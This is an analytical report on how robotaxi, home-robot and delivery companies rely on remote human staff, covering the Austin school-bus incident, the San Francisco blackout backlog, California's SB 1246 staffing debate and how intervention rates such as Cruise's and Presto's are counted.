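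Waymo and Markey also disagree about whether distance matters. Waymo says the route through the network matters far more than the mileage, and that its two US centres have the same delay although they are over 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replies that the delay from the Philippines is two-thirds longer. Both are right, because distance barely affects the delay within the United States but could account for much of the 100-millisecond gap between the US and Philippine centres. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that some of the staff are 8,500 miles away, and light in an optical fibre needs roughly 70 milliseconds to cover that distance.

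The more serious delays last seconds or minutes. The scene may change while an assistant is thinking, making the answer out of date, or a vehicle may block people who need it to move immediately. Axios concluded that the shooting exposed the limits of remote supervision when vehicles or the public need urgent intervention.

### What happens when nobody answers

If the connection fails or remote staff don't answer, the vehicle is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. For example, Aurora's trucks would pull off the freeway, and Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to stop.

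Markey's office reads this as a concession that the vehicles rely on people to get through difficult scenes. They do rely on people to get moving again, but a vehicle that can always stop safely without help meets the SAE test for Level 4. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a safe stop. During a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo cars appeared to halt in intersections and traffic lanes. A commentary published by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society says a car is arguably Level 3 if it waits for help in a live lane where a human driver would not stop. Its author wants the SAE standard to set a minimum for the minimal risk condition, so that a company can't count every stop as a safe one.

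Remote staff also help after a vehicle has stopped. In January 2026, a Waymo car braked but still hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car stopped in the traffic lane. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not follow guidance that was unsafe or didn't match the actual scene, even if a tactician were looking at outdated pictures. The best public test of such claims is an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, which NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes in a preliminary account.

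Just before 8 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus in Texas stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so state law required traffic in both directions to wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and three human drivers then passed the bus.

The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth driver went past. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended, and the driver behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

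Until the remote assistant answered, the car had behaved better than the people around it, stopping where it should have. The assistant's answer, a check meant to make the car safer, then sent it past the bus. Markey's report raises the possibility that the assistant lacked a US licence or was looking at old video. The first seems unlikely because the assistant was in Michigan. The second also seems unlikely because the stop arms were out throughout the exchange, so the video would have had to be many seconds old not to show them. Human error seems more probable, although the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

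The incident also shows that the companies' assurances are weakest when a vehicle sends a question about what it is looking at. Nearly all their examples are of cases like an assistant proposing a path that a cyclist then rides into, where the vehicle can detect the cyclist and refuse. Waymo's firmest promise was only that its system is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions. But a vehicle asks what it is looking at because its own reading is uncertain, so it lacks the information it would need to reject a wrong answer. One remedy would be to keep the car stationary until a second assistant agrees, at least when a mistake could put a child at risk.

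One incident at one company can't show how often this happens, and it is only weak evidence about the other six. Remote staff also didn't cause all of Waymo's trouble with school buses. In the company's recall report, published by NHTSA, the first known case dates from September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo traced this to its software and recalled 3,067 vehicles for an update.

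In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school-bus violations had come after the software update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). It would help to know how many of the later violations began with a remote assistant's answer, because an update that fixes the car's own errors doesn't correct mistakes made by remote staff.

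### Is advice a form of control?

Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) and in its letter that the driving system is always the driver. The system decides when to send a request, keeps driving while it waits, and may discard the answer. Remote assistants can't steer or brake in ordinary service, and the requests aren't designed to help avoid collisions. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that the work met an industry definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving.

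This argument is strong because, if the vehicle handles every split-second decision, a slow connection or a distracted assistant is much less dangerous than it would be with a remote driver. The design also limits what an intruder could do. Aurora makes this point about its trucks, which have no remote steering or braking function for a hacker to seize. The newsletter Changing Lanes, defending Waymo's view from outside the company, describes the assistant as a trusted source of information for a system that remains responsible for its actions. The SAE standard also supports Waymo's view.

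But the argument establishes who controls the vehicle's movements, while people who worry about remote staff often want to know how much the vehicle depends on the staff's judgement. In Austin, the assistant did not control the car, but their one-word answer determined whether it would pass the bus. A company can truthfully say that its staff never drive even when their answers determine what the vehicle does in the most difficult situations.

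Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse over its first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. This is good evidence that the combination of software and people is safe, but it doesn't show how safe the software would be alone, because those miles include whatever help the remote assistants gave.

### Robots in homes and on pavements

Some home robots are sold with remote operation as part of the product. The robotics company 1X opened orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. It told buyers that the robot would do some chores by itself, and that they could schedule a 1X employee to operate it remotely for chores it had not learned. The employee wears a virtual-reality headset and moves the robot's arms and hands directly, which is much closer to remote driving than to remote assistance. Joanna Stern of The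 Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch and found that a person was operating it for everything she saw it do.

1X tells NEO's buyers that a person may take over the robot and lets them choose when, so in that respect they are better informed than robotaxi passengers. The main risk is to privacy, because the operator sees inside the customer's home, while a slow household robot is unlikely to injure anyone as badly as a car could. 1X said that owners could put areas off limits and have people blurred in the operator's view.

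Machines sold as sidewalk delivery robots have relied on remote staff in several different ways. The San Francisco Chronicle reported in 2019 that workers in Colombia were guiding Kiwibot's robots in Berkeley, California, by sending them a new destination point every five to ten seconds. This falls between assistance and driving, because the robot covers each short stretch by itself but a person chooses nearly all of the route. Coco, a delivery company that started in Los Angeles, began with remote pilots who steered its robots. Customers are buying a meal, so they have little reason to ask who is steering. Pedestrians have the most at stake, but they never see the product description. At walking pace a robot can usually stop safely within a few feet, but one that stops on a kerb ramp to wait for its operator may leave a wheelchair user stranded in the road.

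## How many machines one person oversees

How long a stranded robot or car waits for help depends partly on how many people are on duty and how many other machines need them. California's legislature spent much of 2026 arguing over whether the law should set the operator ratio (people on duty to machines in service). The argument was difficult because staff working at a ratio of 1 to 40 can be bored or overwhelmed, depending on how often the machines need help.

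### Waymo's 70 people and 3,000 cars

Waymo has reported about 70 remote assistants on duty and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per person. The California Senate Committee on Transportation rounded this to one person per 40 vehicles. These figures don't quite measure how many vehicles one person oversees.

The 70 are the people on shift, not the total number employed, and news reports can easily miss the difference. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), for example, says the company "employs 70 remote operators". Keeping 70 posts filled around the clock takes about 290 people working 40-hour weeks, plus more to cover holidays and sickness. The 70 also include the Event Response Team, so fewer than 70 people are available for routine questions.

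The 3,000 vehicles are Waymo's whole fleet, and some are always charging, being cleaned or parked. The Assembly Committee on Transportation said it was unclear how many operate at any given time. Waymo reports over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour averaged over day and night. If a car in service covers 12 miles an hour, counting stops, then around 2,000 cars are in service at an average moment and the ratio is closer to 1 to 28. This is a rough estimate because the speed is a guess, and the true ratio also varies with the time of day and the day of the week.

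Human Progress, a website that is enthusiastic about the technology, argues that 70 people could not cover 3,000 vehicles unless the system handled the vast majority of situations alone. The ratio does rule out a remotely driven fleet, since 70 people can't steer 2,000 cars at once, but it leaves room for a person to help briefly on every trip. Seventy people have a combined 4,200 minutes each hour, and Waymo provides about 2,400 rides in that time, which allows a minute and three-quarters per ride.

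### From ratio to workload

To find out how busy the staff are, we need to know how often the vehicles request help and how long each request takes:

*load = vehicles × requests per vehicle-hour × handling time in hours*

The load is the average number of people busy at once. Here is the result for 3,000 vehicles in service and 70 people on duty:

| Requests from each vehicle | Time to handle one | People busy on average |
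|---|---|---|
| One every ten hours | 1 minute | 5 |
| One an hour | 1 minute | 50 |
| One an hour | 2 minutes | 100, so the backlog keeps growing |

The ratio is 1 to 43 in every row. In the top row, 65 people are idle, and Waymo could cut its staff or triple its fleet. In the bottom row, the service breaks down within minutes. Nobody outside Waymo can say which row is closest to the truth, because all seven companies withheld their request rates from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

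Robotics researchers use similar arithmetic to estimate "fan-out", the number of robots that one person can keep working:

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again, including the time spent working out what has gone wrong. The number of robots one person can look after is the neglect time divided by the interaction time, plus one for the robot being helped while the others run. If each robot runs for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can look after 60. If each runs for only nine minutes before needing a minute of help, the number falls to 10.

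Fan-out is an upper limit, and a sensible staffing level would be lower. To oversee 60 such robots, a person would have to work without a pause, and the robots would have to need help in perfect rotation. Some versions of the formula add the time a robot spends waiting to the interaction time, which lowers the result. The formula also fits responding to requests better than it fits monitoring, since a person can watch several video feeds at once but usually helps one machine at a time.

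### Queues and surges

Real requests arrive in clumps. The standard queueing formula for call centres, which assumes that calls arrive at random and vary in length, can be used to estimate the resulting delays. With 70 people on duty and 50 busy on average, about one request in 200 has to wait, for about three seconds. If the vehicles send 36% more requests, 68 people are busy on average and nearly three requests in four have to wait, typically for half a minute. A company can therefore expand its fleet for months without noticeable delays, then face serious ones after a modest further increase.

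The size of the pool matters too. A smaller company with 7 people for 300 vehicles would have the same ratio of staff to vehicles as one with 70 people for 3,000. If vehicles again averaged one request an hour and sessions lasted one minute, its staff would be busy for the same share of the time. But about one request in three would have to wait, because two or three extra requests would be enough to occupy the spare staff. Waymo has a large pool but divides it by certification, so a question that only a few people may answer could be as likely to wait as one at a small company.

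These calculations assume that cars run into trouble independently, but in a surge the same cause affects many cars at once. If 300 vehicles send requests to 70 idle people at the same moment, and each request takes a minute, the first 70 get an answer immediately and the last 20 wait four minutes. That wait may be tolerable for a car in a parking bay, but much less so for one in front of a fire engine. If 50 of the 70 people are already busy with routine work, the 20 who are free need about 15 minutes to clear the surge.

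### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in these requests, which created a backlog and delayed the answers.

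In January, Waymo (2026) gave more detail to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's robotaxi services. Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for hours. The requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. One would expect this delay from a queue that copes until demand nears capacity, although heavier evening traffic may also have contributed.

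The filing also qualifies Waymo's claim that its cars keep working on a problem while they wait for an answer. A car that had requested confirmation at a dark junction stayed put until it got a reply, so the length of the queue determined how long it blocked the road.

829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour, and that the car drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops. Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* misreports this figure as approximately 1,500 stalled vehicles, almost twice the number that were in the area.

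Even infrequent requests from each car could have been enough to overwhelm the staff. If all 829 cars had been in the area at once and each session took a minute, one request from each car every 12 minutes would have kept all 70 people busy, leaving nobody for the rest of the country. This is only an illustration, because the cars were not all there together and the staff count of 70 dates from two months later.

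The city's emergency services had to wait in a separate queue. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. The city's records are incomplete because its staff had more urgent work than logging robotaxi incidents, but they list 42 separate incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides, because the cars that were already stuck were still on the streets.

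The order in which staff answer requests can also matter. The Stanford CIS commentary on the blackout notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. If one car is blocking five, answering the five first achieves nothing, but freeing the one in front may release them all. A system that treats each car as a separate case could easily waste staff time when it is scarcest.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so the cars have the context to cross dark junctions with fewer checks. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also triggers an internal alert. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and is now adapting them to its current scale. This is a sensible fix for blackouts, but it does less for an emergency that Waymo hasn't anticipated, which is why Koopman told Insurance Journal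 (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

Waymo was vaguer about staffing. At a city hearing in March 2026, its director of product management said the company can add assistants as demand rises. But its incident-response manager could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges, KQED reports. Extra staff also help only if they can log in quickly, since in December the service was suspended less than an hour after requests rose.

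### How many vehicles one person can watch

Waymo's assistants respond to requests, but where a service needs someone to watch the vehicles continuously, human attention limits how many one person can oversee. Estimates from experiments have ranged from two to 12 vehicles per person. They vary partly because most experiments mixed watching with helping, so a person who was busy with one vehicle neglected the others.

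Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, separated the two jobs. They asked 24 people to watch three, five, seven and nine simulated vehicles, for 15 minutes at each fleet size. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, describe the set-up in more detail. Each vehicle was a video of a drive through a simulation of the English city of Coventry, shown on one section of a 50-inch screen. A coloured border, a timer and a short text message showed whether the vehicle had stopped and why. The participants decided which vehicles were stuck and passed them to an imaginary colleague. About once every ten minutes, each video showed a situation meant to tempt them to intervene.

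Participants understood events most clearly with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. With three, they tended to micromanage, intervening when the vehicle needed no help. The finding for nine is less certain because two accounts of the study differ. The paper's abstract says people could manage nine temporarily without a significant drop in performance. Coventry University's press release, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), says performance "dropped considerably" at nine. The abstract is probably more reliable, but it only covers short periods.

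The study is useful evidence about monitoring, but it has limits. The participants were experienced drivers with little practice at monitoring, and a 15-minute trial can't reproduce the fifth hour of a night shift. The vehicles also needed attention unusually often, about once every ten minutes. If each situation took a minute of an assistant's time, a fleet of 3,000 would need 300 assistants just to keep up. With fewer such situations, one person might be able to watch more vehicles, or might become drowsy.

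The participants also relied heavily on the vehicles' own messages. They intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle requested help and left it alone 94% of the time when it didn't. This is efficient if the messages are right, but the main reason to have a person watching is to catch problems that a vehicle fails to report. Because the participants mostly followed the messages, the study provides little evidence of how many vehicles one person can watch for unreported problems.

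The result therefore doesn't apply to Waymo. One person for every five vehicles may be about right when staff watch every vehicle, and far more staff than needed when they answer one question per vehicle every few hours. A remote driver responsible for five vehicles couldn't cope if two needed steering at once.

### Approved numbers for drone pilots

Aviation regulators decide this case by case. The current US rule for small drones allows one person to fly only one aircraft at a time, unless the Federal Aviation Administration waives the limit. A delivery company that wants one pilot to oversee several aircraft must justify this to the agency, which approves a maximum number for the company's operation.

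Setting a limit for each company has two advantages over a single ratio for a whole industry. The limit counts only aircraft in the air, so charging drones don't distort it, and the regulator can raise it for a company whose system proves reliable without raising it for everyone else. The disadvantage is that the regulator must judge each application, which requires the kind of data that robotaxi companies keep private. Drones also leave less room for error when many need help at once, because they must land before their batteries run out, whereas a robotaxi that gets no answer can sit in the road for an hour, inconveniencing other people.

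### How California's ratio disappeared

SB 1246 began as an attempt to require at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three robotaxis at all times. Dave Cortese, a Democratic state senator, wrote the bill, and SEIU California, a union of service workers, sponsored it. The bill contained no ratio when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026.

| Version | Required ratio | Technicians sent to the scene | Records about remote staff |
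|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1 to 3 | Must arrive within 10 minutes | Staffing and assignments, with monthly public counts of incidents in which staff took control |
| May 2026 | 1 to 5 | Must leave immediately, with a maximum arrival time to come from the DMV | The same |
| Signed law, in force from July 2028 | None | Must leave immediately, with arrival guidelines to come from the DMV | No explicit duty to record staffing |

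The change to 1 to 5 was among the amendments that the Senate Appropriations Committee recorded on 14 May. The new ratio matched the lower end of Bogg and Birrell's range. In June, the Assembly Committee on Transportation discussed their study at length before recommending that the legislature drop the ratio altogether. It reasoned that the same study found higher numbers of vehicles per person to be safe, that the technology would improve, and that a $5,000 penalty for missing a fixed ratio was too heavy for a new industry. It preferred to see first how companies handled a rule, due in July 2026, requiring them to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.

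Neither side in that discussion had the right evidence, because the study measured people who only watched, and Waymo's assistants don't watch. It can't show that a ratio of 1 to 5 is necessary for the assistants, or that 1 to 9 is safe.

#### The case for a number

Cortese argued that remote staff were responsible for "dozens of vehicles at a time" and that emergency crews had no time to wait for them. SEIU cited the blackout. Writing for the League of California Cities, Conklin (2026) said in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that existing law did not require companies to send anyone to a stalled vehicle, which could leave local emergency staff to deal with it.

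A required ratio of staff to cars would have helped in December. If all 829 cars had sent a one-minute request at once, the last car would have waited 11 minutes with 70 people responding. A rule of one person for every five cars would have required 166 people for those cars alone and cut the longest wait to four minutes. One person for every three cars would have cut it to two. Spare staff are useful whatever causes the surge, including causes no engineer has thought of. An inspector can also check a ratio by counting, without trusting a company's forecast of its own needs.

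The union also had an interest in jobs. It argued that because these vehicles replace human drivers in the United States, the new remote jobs should be there too, and a ratio guarantees a certain number of them. For a fleet of 3,000 with every vehicle in service, a ratio of 1 to 5 means 600 people on duty and a total workforce of about 2,500. This interest may help to explain why the first version of the bill required 1 to 3, when Bogg and Birrell's experiment had favoured five or more vehicles per person, though it doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

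#### The case against it

*California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, made the most precise objection. It argued that the bill set the same ratio for remote drivers and remote assistants, although their jobs are very different, and ignored how often the vehicles request help. The workload formula supports the second point. At one request per vehicle every ten hours, 5 of those 600 people would be busy, and under a fixed ratio a company that halved its request rate would save nothing on staff. This weakens one of the incentives to build cars that need less help.

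The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, the companies' lobby group, opposed writing any ratio into law and wanted the legislature to let the 30-second rule take effect first. This argument is reasonable for the hotline, where the blackout exposed a clear failure. It is weaker for the cars, because the 30-second limit covers officials' calls to the company, not vehicles waiting for an assistant.

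On balance, the critics were right that the ratio was the wrong measure. A limit on waiting times would address the actual danger, and companies could meet it with more staff or better software. They would have to meet it in a simulated surge as well as on an ordinary day. But the limit would work only if someone outside the company could see the waiting times.

#### What the signed law requires

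The chaptered text of SB 1246, the version the state filed as law, replaces the ratio with two duties. The manufacturer must maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of remote sessions it expects to run at once, which it works out from its own design, hazard analysis and planning. It must also arrange its staffing so that remote drivers or assistants can "immediately respond" to every call or incident for which their support is requested. The only exception is for wider telecommunications network failures outside the manufacturer's control.

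Read literally, the staffing duty is stricter than any ratio, because a finite staff can't guarantee that nobody ever waits. In practice, much will depend on the meaning of "immediately", which the law doesn't define. The communications duty is easier to satisfy than it looks, because a company could meet it with bandwidth for 500 sessions but only enough people for 70. The telecommunications exception might excuse some delays when a blackout disables mobile-phone masts, but it would not have covered a backlog like December's, which Waymo attributed to the volume of requests.

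City attorneys and county counsels can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for each failure to send a technician or to warn local authorities of a fleetwide breakdown, and up to $10,000 for a vehicle that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. Those penalties don't apply to the staffing and communications duties. Instead, for most vehicles, the DMV cannot renew a permit or approve a larger operating area unless the manufacturer certifies that it complies.

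The legislature narrowed other provisions too. Early versions required every remote assistant to be in the United States and hold a California driving licence. The signed law requires only remote drivers to be in the US and hold a licence valid in California, so Waymo can keep its assistants in the Philippines. The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance had warned that a fault in a few cars would count as a fleetwide emergency and flood officials with notices. The final definition covers faults that immobilise, or are likely to immobilise, a "substantial number" of one company's vehicles in a single area.

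The loss of the staffing records may matter more than the loss of the ratio. From July 2028, manufacturers must keep records of technicians' response times and of their own responses to fleetwide failures, immobilised vehicles, obstructions, crashes and officials' requests. They must send these records to the DMV every quarter, and the DMV must publish a summary for each manufacturer. The summaries are a gain for cities, which could not see Waymo's confidential stoppage reports after the blackout. But the law no longer explicitly requires a company to record how many remote assistants are on duty, and it does not mention how many requests they receive or how long a vehicle waits for an answer.

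The Assembly Committee on Transportation had considered much of the proposed reporting redundant, because the DMV already collects reports of failures in the driving system. But a request for advice usually isn't a failure of the driving system. The car that requested advice about the school bus in Austin was working as Waymo intended, and so were the cars that stopped to request checks at dark signals in San Francisco. The deleted wording, however, called for counts of incidents in which remote staff exercised "control", so a company whose assistants only give advice could have reported zero.

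## How often people intervene

An intervention rate depends on which events a company counts and what amount of work it divides them by, so the same fleet can look almost independent or heavily reliant on people. A company that counts only the times a person took control can truthfully report zero interventions on a day when its staff answered hundreds of requests.

### One day, four rates

Imagine a robotaxi company with 100 vehicles in service. In one day they complete 2,000 trips and cover 20,000 miles in 1,000 vehicle-hours. They send 400 requests for help, and a remote assistant spends 45 seconds on each. A remote driver also takes control twice. From this log, the company could announce any of the following:

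| Announcement | Calculation | Who would find it useful |
|---|---|---|
| "Our staff help on one trip in five" | 400 requests ÷ 2,000 trips | A passenger |
| "Our staff help once every 50 miles" | 20,000 miles ÷ 400 requests | An engineer comparing two versions of the software on the same roads |
| "Our staff help 0.5% of the time" | 5 hours of help ÷ 1,000 vehicle-hours | A manager planning shifts |
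| "One remote drive per 10,000 miles" | 20,000 miles ÷ 2 remote drives | Anyone who wants to know how often a person takes control |

All four are accurate, although the first assumes that no trip needed help twice. If a badly marked road closure had led to four requests on each of 100 trips, only one trip in 20 would have needed help, but staff would have done the same amount of work.

Rates per mile also improve when vehicles go faster. Suppose the fleet spends the next day on freeways at twice the average speed and again sends 400 requests in 1,000 hours. The company could report one request every 100 miles instead of every 50, even though the software had not changed.

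Describing the 400 requests by their share of time makes human involvement look smallest, because each session is short. But a session's length is a poor guide to its importance. In Austin, a remote assistant gave a one-word answer that wrongly cleared a Waymo car to pass a school bus.

### What to count

A request becomes an intervention only when a person responds to it. Waymo says its vehicles usually resolve their requests before an assistant answers. If the imaginary fleet had done so for 300 of its 400 requests, its assistants would have intervened only once every 200 miles.

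Who starts an intervention also matters. Sometimes the machine requests help, or a fixed rule requires it, as when a software agent must get approval before every payment. In other cases a person steps in without a request, as when someone monitoring the machine sees a hazard or a police officer wants a car moved. An unprompted intervention is often more worrying than a requested one, because the machine may have missed the problem. But zero unprompted interventions is reassuring only if somebody was watching. Waymo's remote assistants don't passively monitor its cars, so few unprompted interventions by them would be weak evidence that the cars miss few problems.

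Interventions also differ in how binding they are. A remote assistant may offer information that the vehicle can reject, or give an approval that the vehicle needs before it will move. A safety monitor's stop button overrides the vehicle, and a remote driver makes all the driving decisions. Less binding interventions can matter just as much as more binding ones, although companies tend to emphasise how rarely staff use the more binding ones.

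It is most informative to know what would have happened without the person. Suppose that in 320 of the 400 requests, the assistant only confirmed what the vehicle was about to do. In another 75, the vehicle would have stayed stuck, and in the last five it would have made a dangerous mistake. The staff then prevented one dangerous mistake every 4,000 miles, which readers could not learn from any of the four announcements.

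The hardest thing to measure is what would have happened without the human input. Engineers can replay a recorded scene in a simulator with that input removed, but the result depends on how the simulated vehicle and other road users behave, and the company usually builds the simulator. People can also make matters worse, as they did in the school-bus case and in Tesla's remote-driving crashes.

### California's disengagement reports

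California made the longest-running public attempt to count interventions in self-driving cars. From 2014, companies testing these cars had to report "disengagements" every year. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, gives the legal definition. A disengagement meant switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. In a driverless vehicle, it meant switching the mode off because the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

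The last reports covered more than nine million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). They excluded vehicles operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service, so they never included Waymo's rides under that permit. Waymo was providing over a million passenger trips a month in the state by September 2025. The reports also excluded systems below Level 3, so they left out Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area.

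Journalists used the reports to rank companies anyway. The figures for 2019 come from thevergetoday.pages.dev's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*, a copy of an article from The Verge:

| Company | Test miles in California | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1.45 million | 0.076 | About 13,000 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 0.082 | About 12,000 |
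| Aurora | 13,429 | 10.6 | About 94 |

Taken at face value, the figures mean that Aurora's test drivers had to take over about 140 times as often as Waymo's. But a company can have a high rate because it tests on difficult streets, uses unfinished software or tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, or a low rate because it drives the same easy route all year. Aurora, Waymo and Cruise all objected to the metric. Aurora had an obvious motive, but Waymo and Cruise had better figures, which makes their objections more credible. Cruise called it a "myth" that disengagements give a meaningful signal of whether a vehicle is ready for commercial use.

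Companies also had to judge which disengagements to report, because the legal definition covered failures and only those takeovers that safety required. Yet California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 changes, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. A company using this broader reading would have reported far more disengagements than one using the narrower reading, even with identical cars. The DMV warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies, and eventually dropped them because they gave no "meaningful safety insights".

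### What the 2026 rules count

California's new rules took effect on 28 April 2026, and most of the new reporting began 120 days later, on 26 August. Companies now send the California DMV monthly reports on several kinds of event, along with their mileage:

- **System failures:** A test driver took over because a malfunction stopped the system from driving reliably.
- **Immobilisations:** A driverless vehicle stopped in an active traffic lane and could not continue until someone retrieved it or drove it, on the spot or remotely.
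- **Hard braking:** During testing, the system braked at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slowed the vehicle by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

Crash reports continue separately, in the federal format. Companies applying to deploy vehicles must also submit a year of event data. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, applicants with Level 3 systems report system failures, while those with Level 4 or 5 systems report immobilisations. The division is sensible because a Level 3 car has a person ready to take over, whereas a driverless car that fails may block the road.

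The new measures are more precise than disengagements. Hard braking has a physical threshold, so a company can't lower its count by deciding that a driver was being cautious. Companies must also report a system failure even if their simulations predict that no crash would have followed, though they still have some discretion to classify a takeover as a precaution rather than a response to a malfunction.

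But the new reports would show little about how much the imaginary fleet relied on its remote staff. None of them requires the number of requests, so the 400 would not be reported as requests. The two remote drives would count as immobilisations only if the vehicles had been stuck in an active traffic lane.

The California State Assembly's paper uses the San Francisco blackout as an example of immobilisation. But by Waymo's account, at most about 60 of its cars' 1,593 long stops would meet the definition, because the cars drove on by themselves after the rest. A car that blocked traffic only until a remote assistant answered would not count. Yet the reporting form lists a command from a remote assistant as one way to clear an immobilised vehicle, even though the definition requires that someone retrieve the vehicle or drive it.

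The 2026 rules should give California better information about malfunctions and blocked roads, but they don't cover how often remote staff intervene. All seven companies refused to disclose that figure to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

### Cruise's figures from 2023

Cruise, which General Motors owned, is one of the few robotaxi companies whose rate of remote assistance has become public. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. California withdrew the company's driverless permits after allegations that it had misrepresented the crash, and Cruise never resumed its driverless service.

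That November, The New York Times reported that Cruise staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise told CNBC that the correct figure was one session every four to five miles. It said that cars often requested help before it was certain that they would need it, for example when roadworks blocked their planned path. It also said that assistants gave directions without driving. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that cars were receiving assistance 2% to 4% of the time. He considered this low enough that reducing it further would save little money.

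The figures "every four to five miles" and "2% to 4% of the time" are compatible, although the first sounds much worse. A car averaging 12 mph in city traffic would have started a session about every 20 to 25 minutes. Each session would have lasted between about 25 seconds and a minute if sessions filled 2% to 4% of the car's time.

Cruise's explanation is plausible, since a car that requests help early may never need it. But the explanation leaves out how many sessions changed what the car did. If nearly all were precautions, Cruise's cars were more capable than the headline rate suggested.

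The figures also show how little the disengagement reports had revealed about how often people helped the cars. Cruise reported about one disengagement every 12,000 miles in 2019, and four years later its cars were starting a remote session every four or five miles. The reports had to include a test driver's urgent takeover but not a remote assistant's advice about roadworks. Because the two rates count different events, the gap between them doesn't mean that the cars had become thousands of times worse or that the 2019 report was false.

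### Presto's drive-through orders

Cruise's customers knew that software was doing most of the driving, but in some other products, people did most or all of the work that the company attributed to software.

Presto Automation, a US restaurant-technology company, sold Presto Voice, a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The company told investors that the system had "non-intervention" rates above 95%, and claimed in five filings that Presto Voice eliminated human order-taking. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) that these rates counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff.

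The first version of Presto's own technology, which it introduced in September 2022, converted a customer's speech to text and displayed it to workers in places such as the Philippines and India. The workers entered 100% of the orders, and the system converted each confirmation back into speech for the customer. In a more advanced version that Presto began testing in June 2023, people entered about 70% of the orders.

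An order could therefore count as a "non-intervention" even if a person had typed all of it. The rate had some use for a restaurant manager, who mainly wants to know whether the kitchen staff can ignore the drive-through. But it gave the wrong impression to investors, who would want to know whether Presto could add restaurants without hiring more people. Presto's executives saw the problem, and in January 2023 one of them warned that the company was advertising accuracy above 95% "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work".

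Presto had exaggerated even by its own definition. In December 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation, it disclosed that restaurants using its own technology averaged 85% and only some reached 95%. Its largest customer used another company's technology, and the SEC gave no measured rate of human involvement for those restaurants.

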